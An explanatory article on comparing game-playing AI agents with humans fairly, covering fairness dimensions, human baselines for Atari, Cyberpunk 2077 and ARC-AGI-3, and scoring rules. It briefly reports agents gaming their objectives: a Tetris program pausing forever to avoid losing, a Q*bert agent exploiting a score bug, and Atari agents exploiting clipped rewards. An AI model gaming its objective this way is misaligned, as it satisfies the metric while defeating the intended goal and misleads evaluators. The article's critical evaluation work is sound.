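# Comparing Automated Agents with Human Players on the Same Game, and Reporting the Result Honestly

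## Why the same game is not the same task for a program and a person

Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence for most of the field's history. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM, lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Video games came next, and by 2026 language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT) could finish small puzzle games that were new to them. Reports of such results nearly always compare the program with a person who scored less, took longer or lost the match. The program and the person played the same game but seldom faced the same task, because they saw different things, acted by different means and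 had prepared differently.

Tetris can introduce the vocabulary. Blocks fall one at a time into a well, the player turns and shifts them, full rows vanish, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. An *agent* is a program that plays by itself, using a fixed script, a trained neural network or a language model. A language model plays through a *harness*, which is software that passes it the state of the well, stores its notes, offers it tools and turns its answers into key presses. The game updates its picture and logic in steps called *frames*, which last about 16.7 milliseconds each at 60 frames a second. The order of the blocks looks random, but the game computes it from a number called the *seed*, so two players with the same seed get the same sequence of blocks. A *save state* is a stored copy of the exact situation, which lets a player resume from that point or retry a bad drop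 as often as they like.

*Game time* is time as the game counts it, and *wall-clock time* is time as measured by a clock in the room. The two differ whenever the game stops. Tom Murphy once built a program for old console games that played Tetris badly, dropping blocks more or less anywhere for the few points each one earned. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it pressed pause. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, mentions this as a comic case of unexpected behaviour, but it also shows why the distinction matters. The program never lost in game time, because the game stayed paused while wall-clock time kept passing. Somebody has to write a rule that decides whether this counts as losing.

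### Seven dimensions of fairness

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) collected complaints that players, journalists and researchers had made about matches between people and machines, and sorted them into seven dimensions. They start from the loose rule that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Those circumstances vary from game to game. For example, physical strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting, but it would be unfair to give the stronger of two chess players better starting pieces.

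*Input* fairness concerns what each side perceives. A Tetris program may receive a list of filled cells, while a person has to read a moving picture. OpenAI Five, an agent for the team game Dota 2, received the health of every unit in sight at once, while a human must click on the units one by one. *Output* fairness concerns how each side acts. A harness may accept "column seven, turned once" as a single command, while a person needs several well-timed key presses for the same drop. Both differences usually favour the machine in video games but hardly matter in board games. For example, a human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones, which did not affect how well it played Go.

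*Experience* is time spent playing, and machines often have far more of it than people. Each agent in DeepMind's AlphaStar played up to 200 years of StarCraft II during training. *Knowledge* is what others have worked out and written down. Deep Blue had tables of openings and endgames that tournament rules would not let a human opponent consult. Machines have mostly had the advantage in knowledge too, though a person who has studied a good strategy guide may know more than a program that starts from nothing.

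*Compute* is the hardest dimension to measure, and the choice of unit decides who comes out ahead. The program examines far more positions than the person, but the person uses far less energy. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put the electricity equivalent of a 20-watt brain over a 90-minute test session at about 0.6 cents, while the AI's best run through one of the benchmark's game sets cost nearly $19,000. Paying the person for the same session cost $115 plus $5 for each completed game.

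The *psychological* dimension of fairness favours the machine almost by definition. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that researchers can put an algorithm through any number of trials without fatigue degrading the results. Ke Jie, another leading Go player who lost to AlphaGo, thought psychology was possibly the weakest part of human beings. In 2019 Canaan and his co-authors judged that *common sense*, by contrast, heavily favoured humans. A person who has never seen a particular game still expects coins to be worth collecting, dragons to be dangerous and cracked walls to give way to bombs. Language models also learn such things from text, so the human advantage has shrunk since then, at least for whatever people have put into words.

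When two humans compete, sports bodies regulate input and output, for instance through weight classes or bans on certain drugs, and treat other differences as skill. People praise a chess player for memorising more openings but are suspicious of a program that has done the same.

### Can there be a fair contest at all?

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is impossible. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a machine that matched people on all seven would need eyes with human blind spots, hands with human precision, a human amount of practice, a childhood, schooling and nerves, which would essentially make it a human.

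Trying to make the contest fair by giving the human more aids or the program fewer abilities leads to absurd results. Programs look ahead by simulating moves, so one could give the human spare boards to try out lines of play, then notes, then opening tables. Some philosophers hold that it makes little difference whether a mental resource is inside or outside the head. If so, nothing rules out a complete Go program as one more aid, and the person would then be playing the program's moves. One could also take from the program whatever looks like mere calculation. But everything a program does is calculation when described closely enough, so by that standard no program could ever show mastery of anything.

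A program's win over a person does not prove human-level intelligence, because any difference between their tasks could explain the win instead. Success at one game also may not carry over to others, since a program that plays Go better than anyone may be unable to cope with a change to the rules without further training.

Claiming that an agent finished first under stated conditions requires neither of these things. The claim covers only an event and its circumstances, including any inequalities between the two sides. It is false only if the conditions were not as stated or the agent did not finish first. However, it may be true but uninteresting. As Madan remarks, nobody would be surprised to learn merely that programs react faster and more precisely than people.

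There are also many positions between those two claims. No match between two people is completely fair on all seven dimensions either, because people also differ in practice, knowledge and nerve. People differ within a narrow band and machines do not, which is a good reason for caution, but a tester still does not have to equalise everything. To support a claim about planning, for example, the tester has to remove the differences that could have produced the result without better planning, and can leave the rest if the report mentions them. The paper's conclusion is also milder than its headline argument. It concludes that game results can be meaningful even though complete fairness is impossible, and observes that after a milestone researchers usually build versions with fewer of the machine's special advantages.

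### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that cannot take the same test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to compare people with machines. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind an ability, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They know something about falling but lack the motor control to show it. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, and he still failed to acquire its grammar.

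When comparing machines with people, Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on the human, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. He mostly discusses image recognition but extends the point to video games, where a program's full view of the map and superhuman response times may explain some of the moves that human experts find nonsensical.

The distinction guards against reading too much into a success. For example, an agent playing the arcade game Q*bert finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random, until a bug made the score climb to nearly a million. The score was real, but it is poor evidence that the agent could play Q*bert as the game's designers intended.

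The other mistake is to read too much into a failure. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions, provides an example. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a human baseline, and an agent that matches or beats the baseline on every level gets 100%. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.33% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company then switched to a harness that kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condensed long histories. With it, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official board had got past the first. Losing its earlier reasoning had limited Sol's performance, in Firestone's sense of the word.

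*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With the same GPT-5.6 Sol and no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets), the score rose to 95.35%, after a second run with more reasoning on any game that had scored below 80. This result can be read as the harness letting the model show what it could do, or as partly due to a method that people supplied. ARC Prize takes the second view of a similar harness, in which the model could write and run code. It attributes that result to the model and tools together, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

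The choice of harness still affects the scores of newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that carries its reasoning forward and 70.3% with the standard one. The standard harness shows how models compare through one minimal interface, while the other shows what this model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, so neither figure is the model's "true" score.

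### Three questions a comparison may answer

Much of the disagreement over matches between people and machines comes from using one result to answer several different questions, such as who wins under given rules, who makes better decisions at equal speed, and who learns an unfamiliar game with less experience.

A referee can decide who wins under given rules. In Tetris, the rules might be one game each on the same seed, with no save states, and the highest score after ten minutes of wall-clock time wins. This doesn't require slowing the program down or shortening its training. The rules do have to cover awkward cases in advance, such as pausing and the use of bugs. The Q*bert agent's million points count if the rules permit glitches, and a person later reproduced the trick on a real console, so humans can do it too.

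To find out whether a program or a person makes better decisions, the tester must take speed and dexterity out of the contest. One way is to handicap the program. Madan prefers to help the person, who would play in slow motion and time each button press frame by frame, as some hobbyists already do to build the fastest possible playthrough of a game. In Tetris, the game could wait until each side has chosen where the block goes. A program can still examine a great many placements in the time a person needs for one, so the tester must also decide how long each side may think. Practice can stay unequal. Madan argues that what matters is the quality of the decisions at the time of testing, however many matches or years it took to get there, and that a program's training is hard to compare with the evolution behind a human brain.

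Both sides must also be trying to do the same thing. People who solve the Rubik's Cube competitively mostly use a method that takes about 55 moves, although 20 are always enough, because they race against the clock and the longer method is quick to recognise and execute. A program that uses fewer moves has therefore not beaten them at what they were trying to do.

Testing who learns faster requires nearly the opposite conditions. Prior practice is harmless when the question is who decides better, but it ruins a test of learning speed. Ordinary Tetris is useless for this test because most people know it and any language model has read about it, so the tester would have to invent a game. Reaction speed matters little if the game is turn-based. The tester counts each player's experience with the game from first contact onward.

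The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how to measure the effort of learning a game. The team recorded how many actions human testers took, all of them playing each game for the first time, and estimated the fewest actions that someone who already understood the game would need. The gap between that estimate and the best first attempts is the number of actions spent exploring and working out the rules. An agent that had trained on the same games could skip most of those actions, so its score would be weak evidence of its ability to learn.

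Language models can now succeed at small puzzle games they have not seen before. With its reasoning carried forward, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize, whose baseline came from roughly 500 members of the public. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports an earlier paper by Julian Togelius, who helped develop the seven dimensions, and his colleagues, who said that a language model facing an unfamiliar game will almost certainly fail. They attribute people's lead to lived experience. One kind of trial-and-error agent may need four million keyboard inputs, some 37 hours of play, to finish a game whose mechanics a person usually grasps in under ten hours.

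Togelius and his colleagues have in mind a much larger test, in which an agent would play the hundred most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store without prior training on any of them and with only as much playing time as a person would need. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Many commercial games have neither property, so a high score on the benchmark does not establish how well an agent would do on them.

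## Choosing the human result to compare with

The same playthrough can defensibly be reported as faster or slower than humans, depending on which players the tester picks for comparison. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that plays open-world games from the screen image. Its makers timed it on the opening act of a storyline in the role-playing game Genshin Impact. The agent needed 56 minutes, players new to the game needed 78 on average, and expert players needed 53. The makers wrote that the agent had reached "expert human-level efficiency", which seems fair for a gap of three minutes on a mission of about an hour.

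A *human baseline* is the human result that a tester compares with the agent's, together with the rule for choosing it. Readers need the rule as much as the number. The 78-minute average is for newcomers, so it cannot support a claim about skilled players. It would also mean something different if it left out newcomers who gave up.

### Records, panels and ordinary players

A world record, the best accepted result by any human, is the only baseline that can support the claim that an agent outplays every human, which is what most readers take "superhuman" to mean. But a record is the best of a great many attempts, often by people who have spent years on one game, so comparing it with an agent's average means comparing an exceptional game with a typical one. Records also tend to be weaker in obscure games, where few people compete for them. And speedrunners may play so differently from everyone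 else that they are almost doing a different activity. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) compares the agents' 27 hours with both a 45-hour median for human players and a speedrun record of under seven minutes.

Comparing an agent with a panel of experts supports a narrower claim, that the agent plays about as well as skilled people under the same conditions. The tester can watch the panel play and hold the conditions fixed, which is impossible with a record set years ago. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), three people got the same game guide, screen size and five-minute limit per level as the agents, and up to 20 attempts at each level. With only three players, one unusual player can shift the average considerably. "Expert" can also mean different things. These three came from the pool that supplied the project's expert annotators, which does not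 make them leading players of the games tested.

Ordinary players are the right comparison for a claim about what most people can do. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, reports results for 13 people recruited to play the games through. They finished 97.1% of the time, in 26 minutes and 1,142 steps on average. The aim was to find out whether people could finish the games in reasonable time, and 13 players are enough for that. A claim that an agent is faster than the typical player would need more people and some account of how they compare with the public.

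Game companies have far larger samples because their software records what players do, without relying on volunteers or memory. *Estimating player completion rate in mobile puzzle games using reinforcement learning* (2023) relates the number of steps that agents needed on levels of Lily's Garden, a mobile puzzle game, to the behaviour of about 900,000 players. But players who quit early never reach the later levels, so the typical player of level 300 is more persistent than the typical player of level 3.

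The cheapest baseline is one paid tester. It supports only the claim that an agent scores higher than that person did after a certain amount of practice. For years, researchers drew much broader conclusions from the best-known example.

### The Atari tester

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., DeepMind, 2015) presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games by trial and error, from the screen image and the score. The human baseline for each game was the average score of a professional games tester, who practised for about two hours and then played around 20 *episodes* of at most five minutes each. An episode is one game from its start until it ends or time runs out. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at 60 frames a second with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of about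 38 days of play.

Atari scores differ wildly in size, so the team put them on one scale, the *human-normalised score*:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the agent's average score, "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the baseline. Random play scores 0% and the baseline scores 100%. Subtracting the random score removes the points that any player would get.

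In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The human record is 864, the maximum possible score, because the game has two walls worth 432 points each.

- Against the tester: (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%.
- Against the record: (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 862.3, or 46%.

Both lines describe the same play by DQN, which is thirteen times as far above random play as the tester was and less than halfway from random play to the best human result. On the tester's scale, the record is 862.3 / 30.1, or 2,865%. Dividing DQN's 1,327% by that figure converts it to the record's scale and gives 46% again.

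The formula gives misleadingly high percentages when the tester scored only slightly above random play. In Video Pinball, random play scored about 16,257 and the tester about 17,298, a difference of only 1,041 points. DQN's score of 42,684 therefore became 2,539%, the highest in the comparison. DQN did play better than the tester, but its percentage is so high mostly because that difference is so small. A few games like this can dominate a mean over all the games, so a median is safer.

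Mnih and colleagues described DQN's level as comparable to a professional games tester's, and their protocol supports that for many of the games. They counted a game as a success when DQN reached 75% of the tester's score, which it did on 29 of the 49 games. Later papers reused the tester's scores as "the human baseline" and called anything above 100% superhuman. This was a problem because beating a professional tester who had two hours with each game doesn't show that an agent is better than the best human players.

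### World records and unlimited time

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester, whom they call a beginner, with the human world records on the website Twin Galaxies. They found records for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the tester's scale, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, had a median of about 200% on the same scale, which looked like twice human level. Against the records, the median of its published scores was 4.2%.

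The paper's second change concerned the time limit on episodes. Researchers usually stopped an episode after 30 minutes, and some after five. In easy games such as Atlantis or Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed, and a 30-minute result is about six times a five-minute one. Several agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis because they all survived to the time limit. Human record holders had played for several hours, so comparing their scores with half an hour of an agent's play is unfair to the agent.

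Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit on episodes, but ran into a bug in BattleZone. The emulator sometimes got stuck, and more than 20 hours of further play neither scored a point nor ended the game. They therefore stopped an episode after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours in total. They then tested Rainbow and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under each time limit, with scores normalised to the world records.

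| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow: median score | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow: games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN: median score | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN: games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Lifting the 30-minute limit raised the agents' medians by only about half a percentage point, because the limit matters only in games where the agent survives long enough to reach it. The change of baseline accounts for nearly all of the fall from 200%. Rainbow's median under the 30-minute limit is lower here (2.61%) than with its published scores (4.2%) because the training rules are stricter. For example, the emulator randomly repeats some of the agent's inputs.

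Comparing agents with human records favors the humans, because the agents' scores are averages over 100 consecutive episodes and each human record is one person's best game. A typical game by the record holder would also fall short of 100%. This bias doesn't justify calling agents at 3% "superhuman", but it would matter a lot for an agent at 80%.

Some of the low scores also came from training agents on a slightly different goal from the human players'. During training, researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a strike in Bowling was worth no more to the agent than a single pin. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist, it found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until time ran out.

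In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester's score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objects to calling this superhuman. It uses human world records as the standard instead, and says a superhuman agent should also learn as efficiently as people do. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan and colleagues reported that their agent beat 24 of those records within a billion frames of training, or about 193 days of play at normal speed. Its margin over random play was, on average, more than 100 times the tester's (a mean score of over 10,000%), but it was still below the best human on more than half of the games.

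Learning speed matters only to a claim about learning. The Atari records cannot support such a claim because they do not show how long the record holders practiced.

### Lumine 2 and the times that players report

Long story games often have no tester or panel to compare with, because few people can be paid to play for 25 hours under observation. Writers instead use times that players have submitted to a website. This happened in December 2026 with Lumine 2, the successor to the Genshin Impact agent, from a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The agent sees the screen and sends keyboard and mouse inputs in real time, on a single consumer graphics card that also runs the game. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours (Zou, 2026). According to the abstract of *Lumine 2*, it is the first agent, to the team's knowledge,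 to complete the main storyline of a modern big-budget game.

The abstract contains no human times. The comparison comes from Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, who sets the run against the roughly 27.3 hours that the average player needs according to HowLongToBeat, a site where players log how long games took them. He does not specify whether 27.3 is a mean or a median, and that turns out to matter. In 2024 the site's *Cyberpunk 2077* page gave four figures for the main story, drawn from about 1,600 submissions. Staff at GamesRadar who had finished the game offered their own estimate in GamesRadar's *How long to beat Cyberpunk 2077?*

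| Human time for the main story | Hours | Lumine 2, at 23.7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average player, as cited by Faisal | about 27.3 | 3.6 hours faster |
| Mean, 2024 | 26 h 9 min | about 2 h 30 min faster |
| Median, 2024 | 24 h 29 min | about 47 min faster |
| "Leisure" pace, 2024 | 42 h 39 min | about 19 hours faster |
| "Rushed" pace, 2024 | 17 h 39 min | about 6 hours slower |
| Main missions only, GamesRadar staff | 15 to 20 | about 4 to 9 hours slower |

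The agent's lead over the median player is about 3%. Its lead over the mean is larger because a few very slow players raise the mean. Players who are trying to finish quickly beat the agent comfortably.

The site's figure for the same game has also changed over time. Inverse once quoted it as 22½ hours, alongside other outlets' estimates of 15 to 40 hours. By 2024, the headline figure on the *Cyberpunk 2077* page was 25 hours. Measured against the earlier figure, Lumine 2 would have been slower than the average player.

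The people who submit times are volunteers who like logging their games, and they tend to finish them. In 2024 about 14,000 users had marked Cyberpunk 2077 as beaten and only 2.8% had marked it as abandoned. By contrast, a developer quoted in PC Gamer's *How long is Cyberpunk 2077?* said the studio's statistics for its previous game, The Witcher 3, showed that "tremendous numbers of people" never reached the end. If anything similar holds for Cyberpunk 2077, the average buyer has no completion time.

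Nobody watches the submitters play. They may take their times from a console's clock, which keeps running while they are away, or from a saved game, which can omit the time they lost by dying and reloading. Small samples make this worse. Three days after the release of The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom, HowLongToBeat posted average times of 48.5 hours for the story and 96 hours for everything. AUTOMATON's *HowLongToBeat’s “48.5 hours to beat Tears of the Kingdom” claim sparks debate* points out that the story average came from ten submissions. Fewer than 96 hours had passed since the release, so the times for everything must have come from people with early copies or from guesswork. The 1,600 submissions for Cyberpunk 2077 are much better evidence. Asking publishers might not solve the problem because, as The Ringer noted in 2016, their times would not always be trustworthy either.

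It is also unclear what a submitted time includes. HowLongToBeat defines "Main Story" as completing the main objectives, "just enough to see the credits roll", which doesn't specify whether the player watched the long conversations or skipped them. PC Gamer's *Do you check how long games take to finish* suggests that the figures reflect a player who skips them. An agent that skipped every scene and a person who listened to them would differ by hours even if they played equally well.

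Faisal notes that the published material on the agent gives no success rates or retry counts for each game. If the team ran the game once, 23.7 hours is a typical result as far as anyone can tell. If they ran it ten times and reported the fastest finish, the right human figure would be the best of ten playthroughs, which is much closer to the "rushed" time.

The agent was not new to the game either. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, and Zou specifically notes that it never saw the expansion Phantom Liberty in training, which implies that it had seen the main game. Most submitters were presumably playing for the first time, since the site listed 836 replays and 14,000 completions. The expansion is therefore better evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar material, although the abstract gives no time for it. The 2024 page listed 13 hours for the expansion's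 main story, based on 650 submissions.

Lumine 2 finished the main story in 23.7 hours of real-time play, which is within the range reported by players who finish it. This is a striking result, because an agent that got lost or stuck for long stretches would have fallen far outside that range. The evidence does not support the claim that Lumine 2 is faster than the average player, or any claim about how reliably it finishes.

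### Matching the human result to the claim

A workable rule is to write the claim first and then pick the human result that could prove it wrong. A claim that an agent is "better than any human" should be compared with the human record, since one better result disproves it. A claim of "expert level" requires results from several named or ranked experts who played under the same conditions as the agent. A claim that an agent is "as good as an ordinary person" requires a sample of ordinary people, including those who failed. Self-reported times can show that an agent's time is roughly normal, but they are a poor basis for claiming it is a few per cent faster. ARC-AGI-3's first-time players are a suitable comparison for a claim about learning new games, but not for one about mastery. If the right human result does not exist, the tester has to narrow the claim to fit the results available.

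The next three checks are on whether both sides played the same thing, starting with the game's version. HowLongToBeat pools times from consoles and PCs going back to Cyberpunk 2077's release in December 2020, while Lumine 2 played on a PC in 2026. The studio has kept changing the game, and in October 2026 VGC's *Cyberpunk 2077 is getting another big update* (2026) reported that version 2.5 would add new content. A patch that rebalances combat or moves a mission changes how long the story takes.

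The human result should also come from the same difficulty setting as the agent's. An agent on the easiest setting should be compared with people who played on that setting. The outlets that Inverse surveyed had all played on average difficulty, but a pooled average combines results from whatever settings people chose.

The third check is whether the humans and the agent had the same goal. A player on HowLongToBeat may have spent time exploring the city, and the Bowling agent was collecting single pins. If the version, difficulty or goal differs, the tester can rerun the agent under the humans' conditions or find people who played under the agent's. If neither is possible, the report should state the difference in the same sentence as the number.

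## Testing people and scoring both sides on one scale

When no suitable human result exists, the tester has to produce one by having people play the game. Teams that do this often leave out details a reader needs. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks, most of which test AI models with questions about images. Of the 49 with a reported human baseline, only one mentioned a time limit for the people answering. The time limit matters because people who score 80% with ten seconds per question might score higher with ten minutes.

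### Recruiting, briefing and paying people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what to report about a human baseline: the number of participants, how the tester recruited them, their qualifications, the resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Reports comparing agents with human players on a game can use the same list.

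A test of newcomers should exclude anyone who has seen the game before and members of the research team, who already have ideas about how to do the task. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, by Hannah Cowley and colleagues, describes a study in which participants saw five examples each of five kinds of object, then a single example of a sixth kind, and had to sort new pictures into the six kinds. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes that nobody could have met before, and the team barred people who had taken part in its laboratory's earlier studies. If the pictures had shown familiar things such as cats and dogs, the human result would not have been evidence of learning from one example. On the easy trials, the 134 participants recognised the sixth kind about as accurately as the others (95.8% against 94.6%), while a program's accuracy fell from 92.7%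 on the others to 54.4% on the sixth.

A small pilot should come first, to check whether people understand the instructions and measure how long the task takes. Cowley's team used the pilot times to set pay at roughly $15 an hour. The team also reserved about one trial in ten for checks to catch inattentive participants, a particular risk online.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. They recruited 64 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants, and gave them a tutorial on the controls and a check level before the real games. Without the tutorial, a person who couldn't find the right button might look like one who didn't understand the game.

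Instructions can also give people a different goal from the agent's. Liu and colleagues asked participants for detailed commentary rather than speed, and the successful playthroughs averaged about 950 actions, compared with about 685 per game in the official baseline. The instructions may not explain the whole gap, since the mix of games differed and a few slow players can raise an average. Still, these playthroughs would make a poor baseline for efficiency.

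A flat fee gives people little reason to keep trying at a hard game. A bonus for each solved game gives them more reason, but in a short session it may also encourage them to drop a hard game and try the next.

### Time limits, practice and people who give up

The number of attempts can change the result as much as the choice of people. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, three people passed 83% of the levels within five attempts and 92% within ten, with no further gain at twenty. The agent running on GPT-5.4 passed 67% within five attempts, 75% within ten and 82% within twenty, so the human lead was 16 percentage points after five attempts and 10 after twenty.

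Some testers measure both first-time and practised play. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GameWorld, a benchmark of 34 browser games, used two computer science graduate students as its human players. One had never seen the games, while the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. Both had the same limit of 100 actions per task as the agents. With only one person in each role, nobody can separate the effect of practice from other differences between the two students.

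First attempts are hard to guarantee outside a controlled setting. When ARC Prize put three early ARC-AGI-3 games online in 2025, more than 1,200 people played them over 3,900 times in total. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that some may have played anonymously before logging in, so the organisers did not use these results for scoring and planned a controlled study instead.

The tester must also decide what to do with people who give up. Liu and colleagues asked each of their 64 participants to complete three games, which would make 192 playthroughs, but the dataset contains only the 144 successful ones. That dataset suits a study of how people solve games, but a median taken from it would describe only successful players.

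Suppose nine people try a level. Five finish it in 10, 12, 16, 20 and 30 actions, and four give up. The median of the finishers is 16. If the tester ranks the four who gave up below everyone who finished, the median of all nine is 30. If one of the finishers had given up instead, the middle person would not have finished, and the tester should report that most people failed the level. Both medians are legitimate, but a report should make clear which one it uses.

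Testers may also want to exclude people who barely tried. They should set the rule for this in advance, because a person who gets confused and quits can look just like one who made no effort.

### The ARC-AGI-3 study

ARC Prize ran its controlled study at a testing centre in San Francisco. Members of the public came for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each unfamiliar game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers told them which actions were available but did not mention ARC Prize or AI testing. Each game had a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The post lists a base payment of about $130, not the $115 that ARC Prize gave later, plus a $5 bonus for each solved game.

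The published number of participants varies. The post, from April 2026, gives 458, the technical report as revised six days later gives 486, and ARC Prize wrote "approximately 500" in September. The organisers have not accounted for the difference of 28. They excluded low-effort sessions, so one figure may count people before that step and the other after it, but this is a guess. "More than 450" is safe, and the uncertainty does not affect the results for individual games, which ARC Prize published separately for the 25 public ones. Five of those games and the total look like this:

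| Game | Attempts | Solved every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| su15 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. ARC Prize still describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people solved each game independently. The organisers required this of every game they included. They tested 414 candidates and sent those that fewer than two people could solve back to their developers. The phrase therefore rules out impossible games but does not show how an average person would do.

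The same wording caused confusion with ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, where "100%" also meant that at least two people had at least partly solved each task. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the average person scored 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* expresses doubt that anyone could score 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

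A person who fails a game might still have been able to solve it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a median of 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones, so at least half of the failures ended long before the time limit. Some of these people might have succeeded with more patience or a larger bonus.

### From action counts to a score

ARC Prize turns action counts into a score that it calls *relative human action efficiency* (RHAE). Under the current rule, in its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. People who gave up do not count, as in the calculation above that gave 16. The baseline for the last level of bp35 therefore comes from two of the 14 people who tried the game.

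For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The organisers square the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions to penalise agents that finish by trying everything. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

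Anyone recomputing scores could misapply the cap. The equation in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum. The scoring documentation limits the level score itself to 1.15, and Han and colleagues describe the official scorer the same way. If the cap works this way, an agent gets the maximum once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

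Later levels count for more, because the first is deliberately easy and the later ones combine what the player has learned. Each level's weight is its number. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so an agent that completes only the first four levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

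### The rule change of April 2026

At launch in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count, and the maximum level score was 100%. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player's count and raised the maximum to 115%. If five people complete a level in 8, 10, 16, 25 and 40 actions, the baseline is 10 under the original rule and 16 under the new one.

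| Agent's actions | Score under the launch rule | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (10/20)² = 25% | (16/20)² = 64% |
| 16 | (10/16)² = 39% | (16/16)² = 100% |
| 8 | 100% (maximum) | 115% (maximum) |

The median player would have scored only 39% under the launch rule. Critics had objected online to comparing models with the second-best human on each level rather than with an average one. They also complained that squaring made the models' scores look tiny, that the score did not show how many levels a model had completed, and that the participants were people who had signed up for puzzles. ARC Prize replies that it did not select participants for puzzle-solving experience or ability.

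The organisers gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, and the baseline was so demanding that a player who chose unluckily lost much of the score however well they played afterwards. Second, a player could easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still finish below 100% because of one weak level.

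The higher maximum fixes this second problem by letting good levels make up for a weak one. In a five-level game, for example, an agent might beat the baseline by enough to earn the maximum on the first four levels, but need 23 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20, and score 76% there. Under the old maximum, its game score is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.76) / 15, or 92%. Under the new one, it is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.76) / 15, which is over 100% and so counts as 100%.

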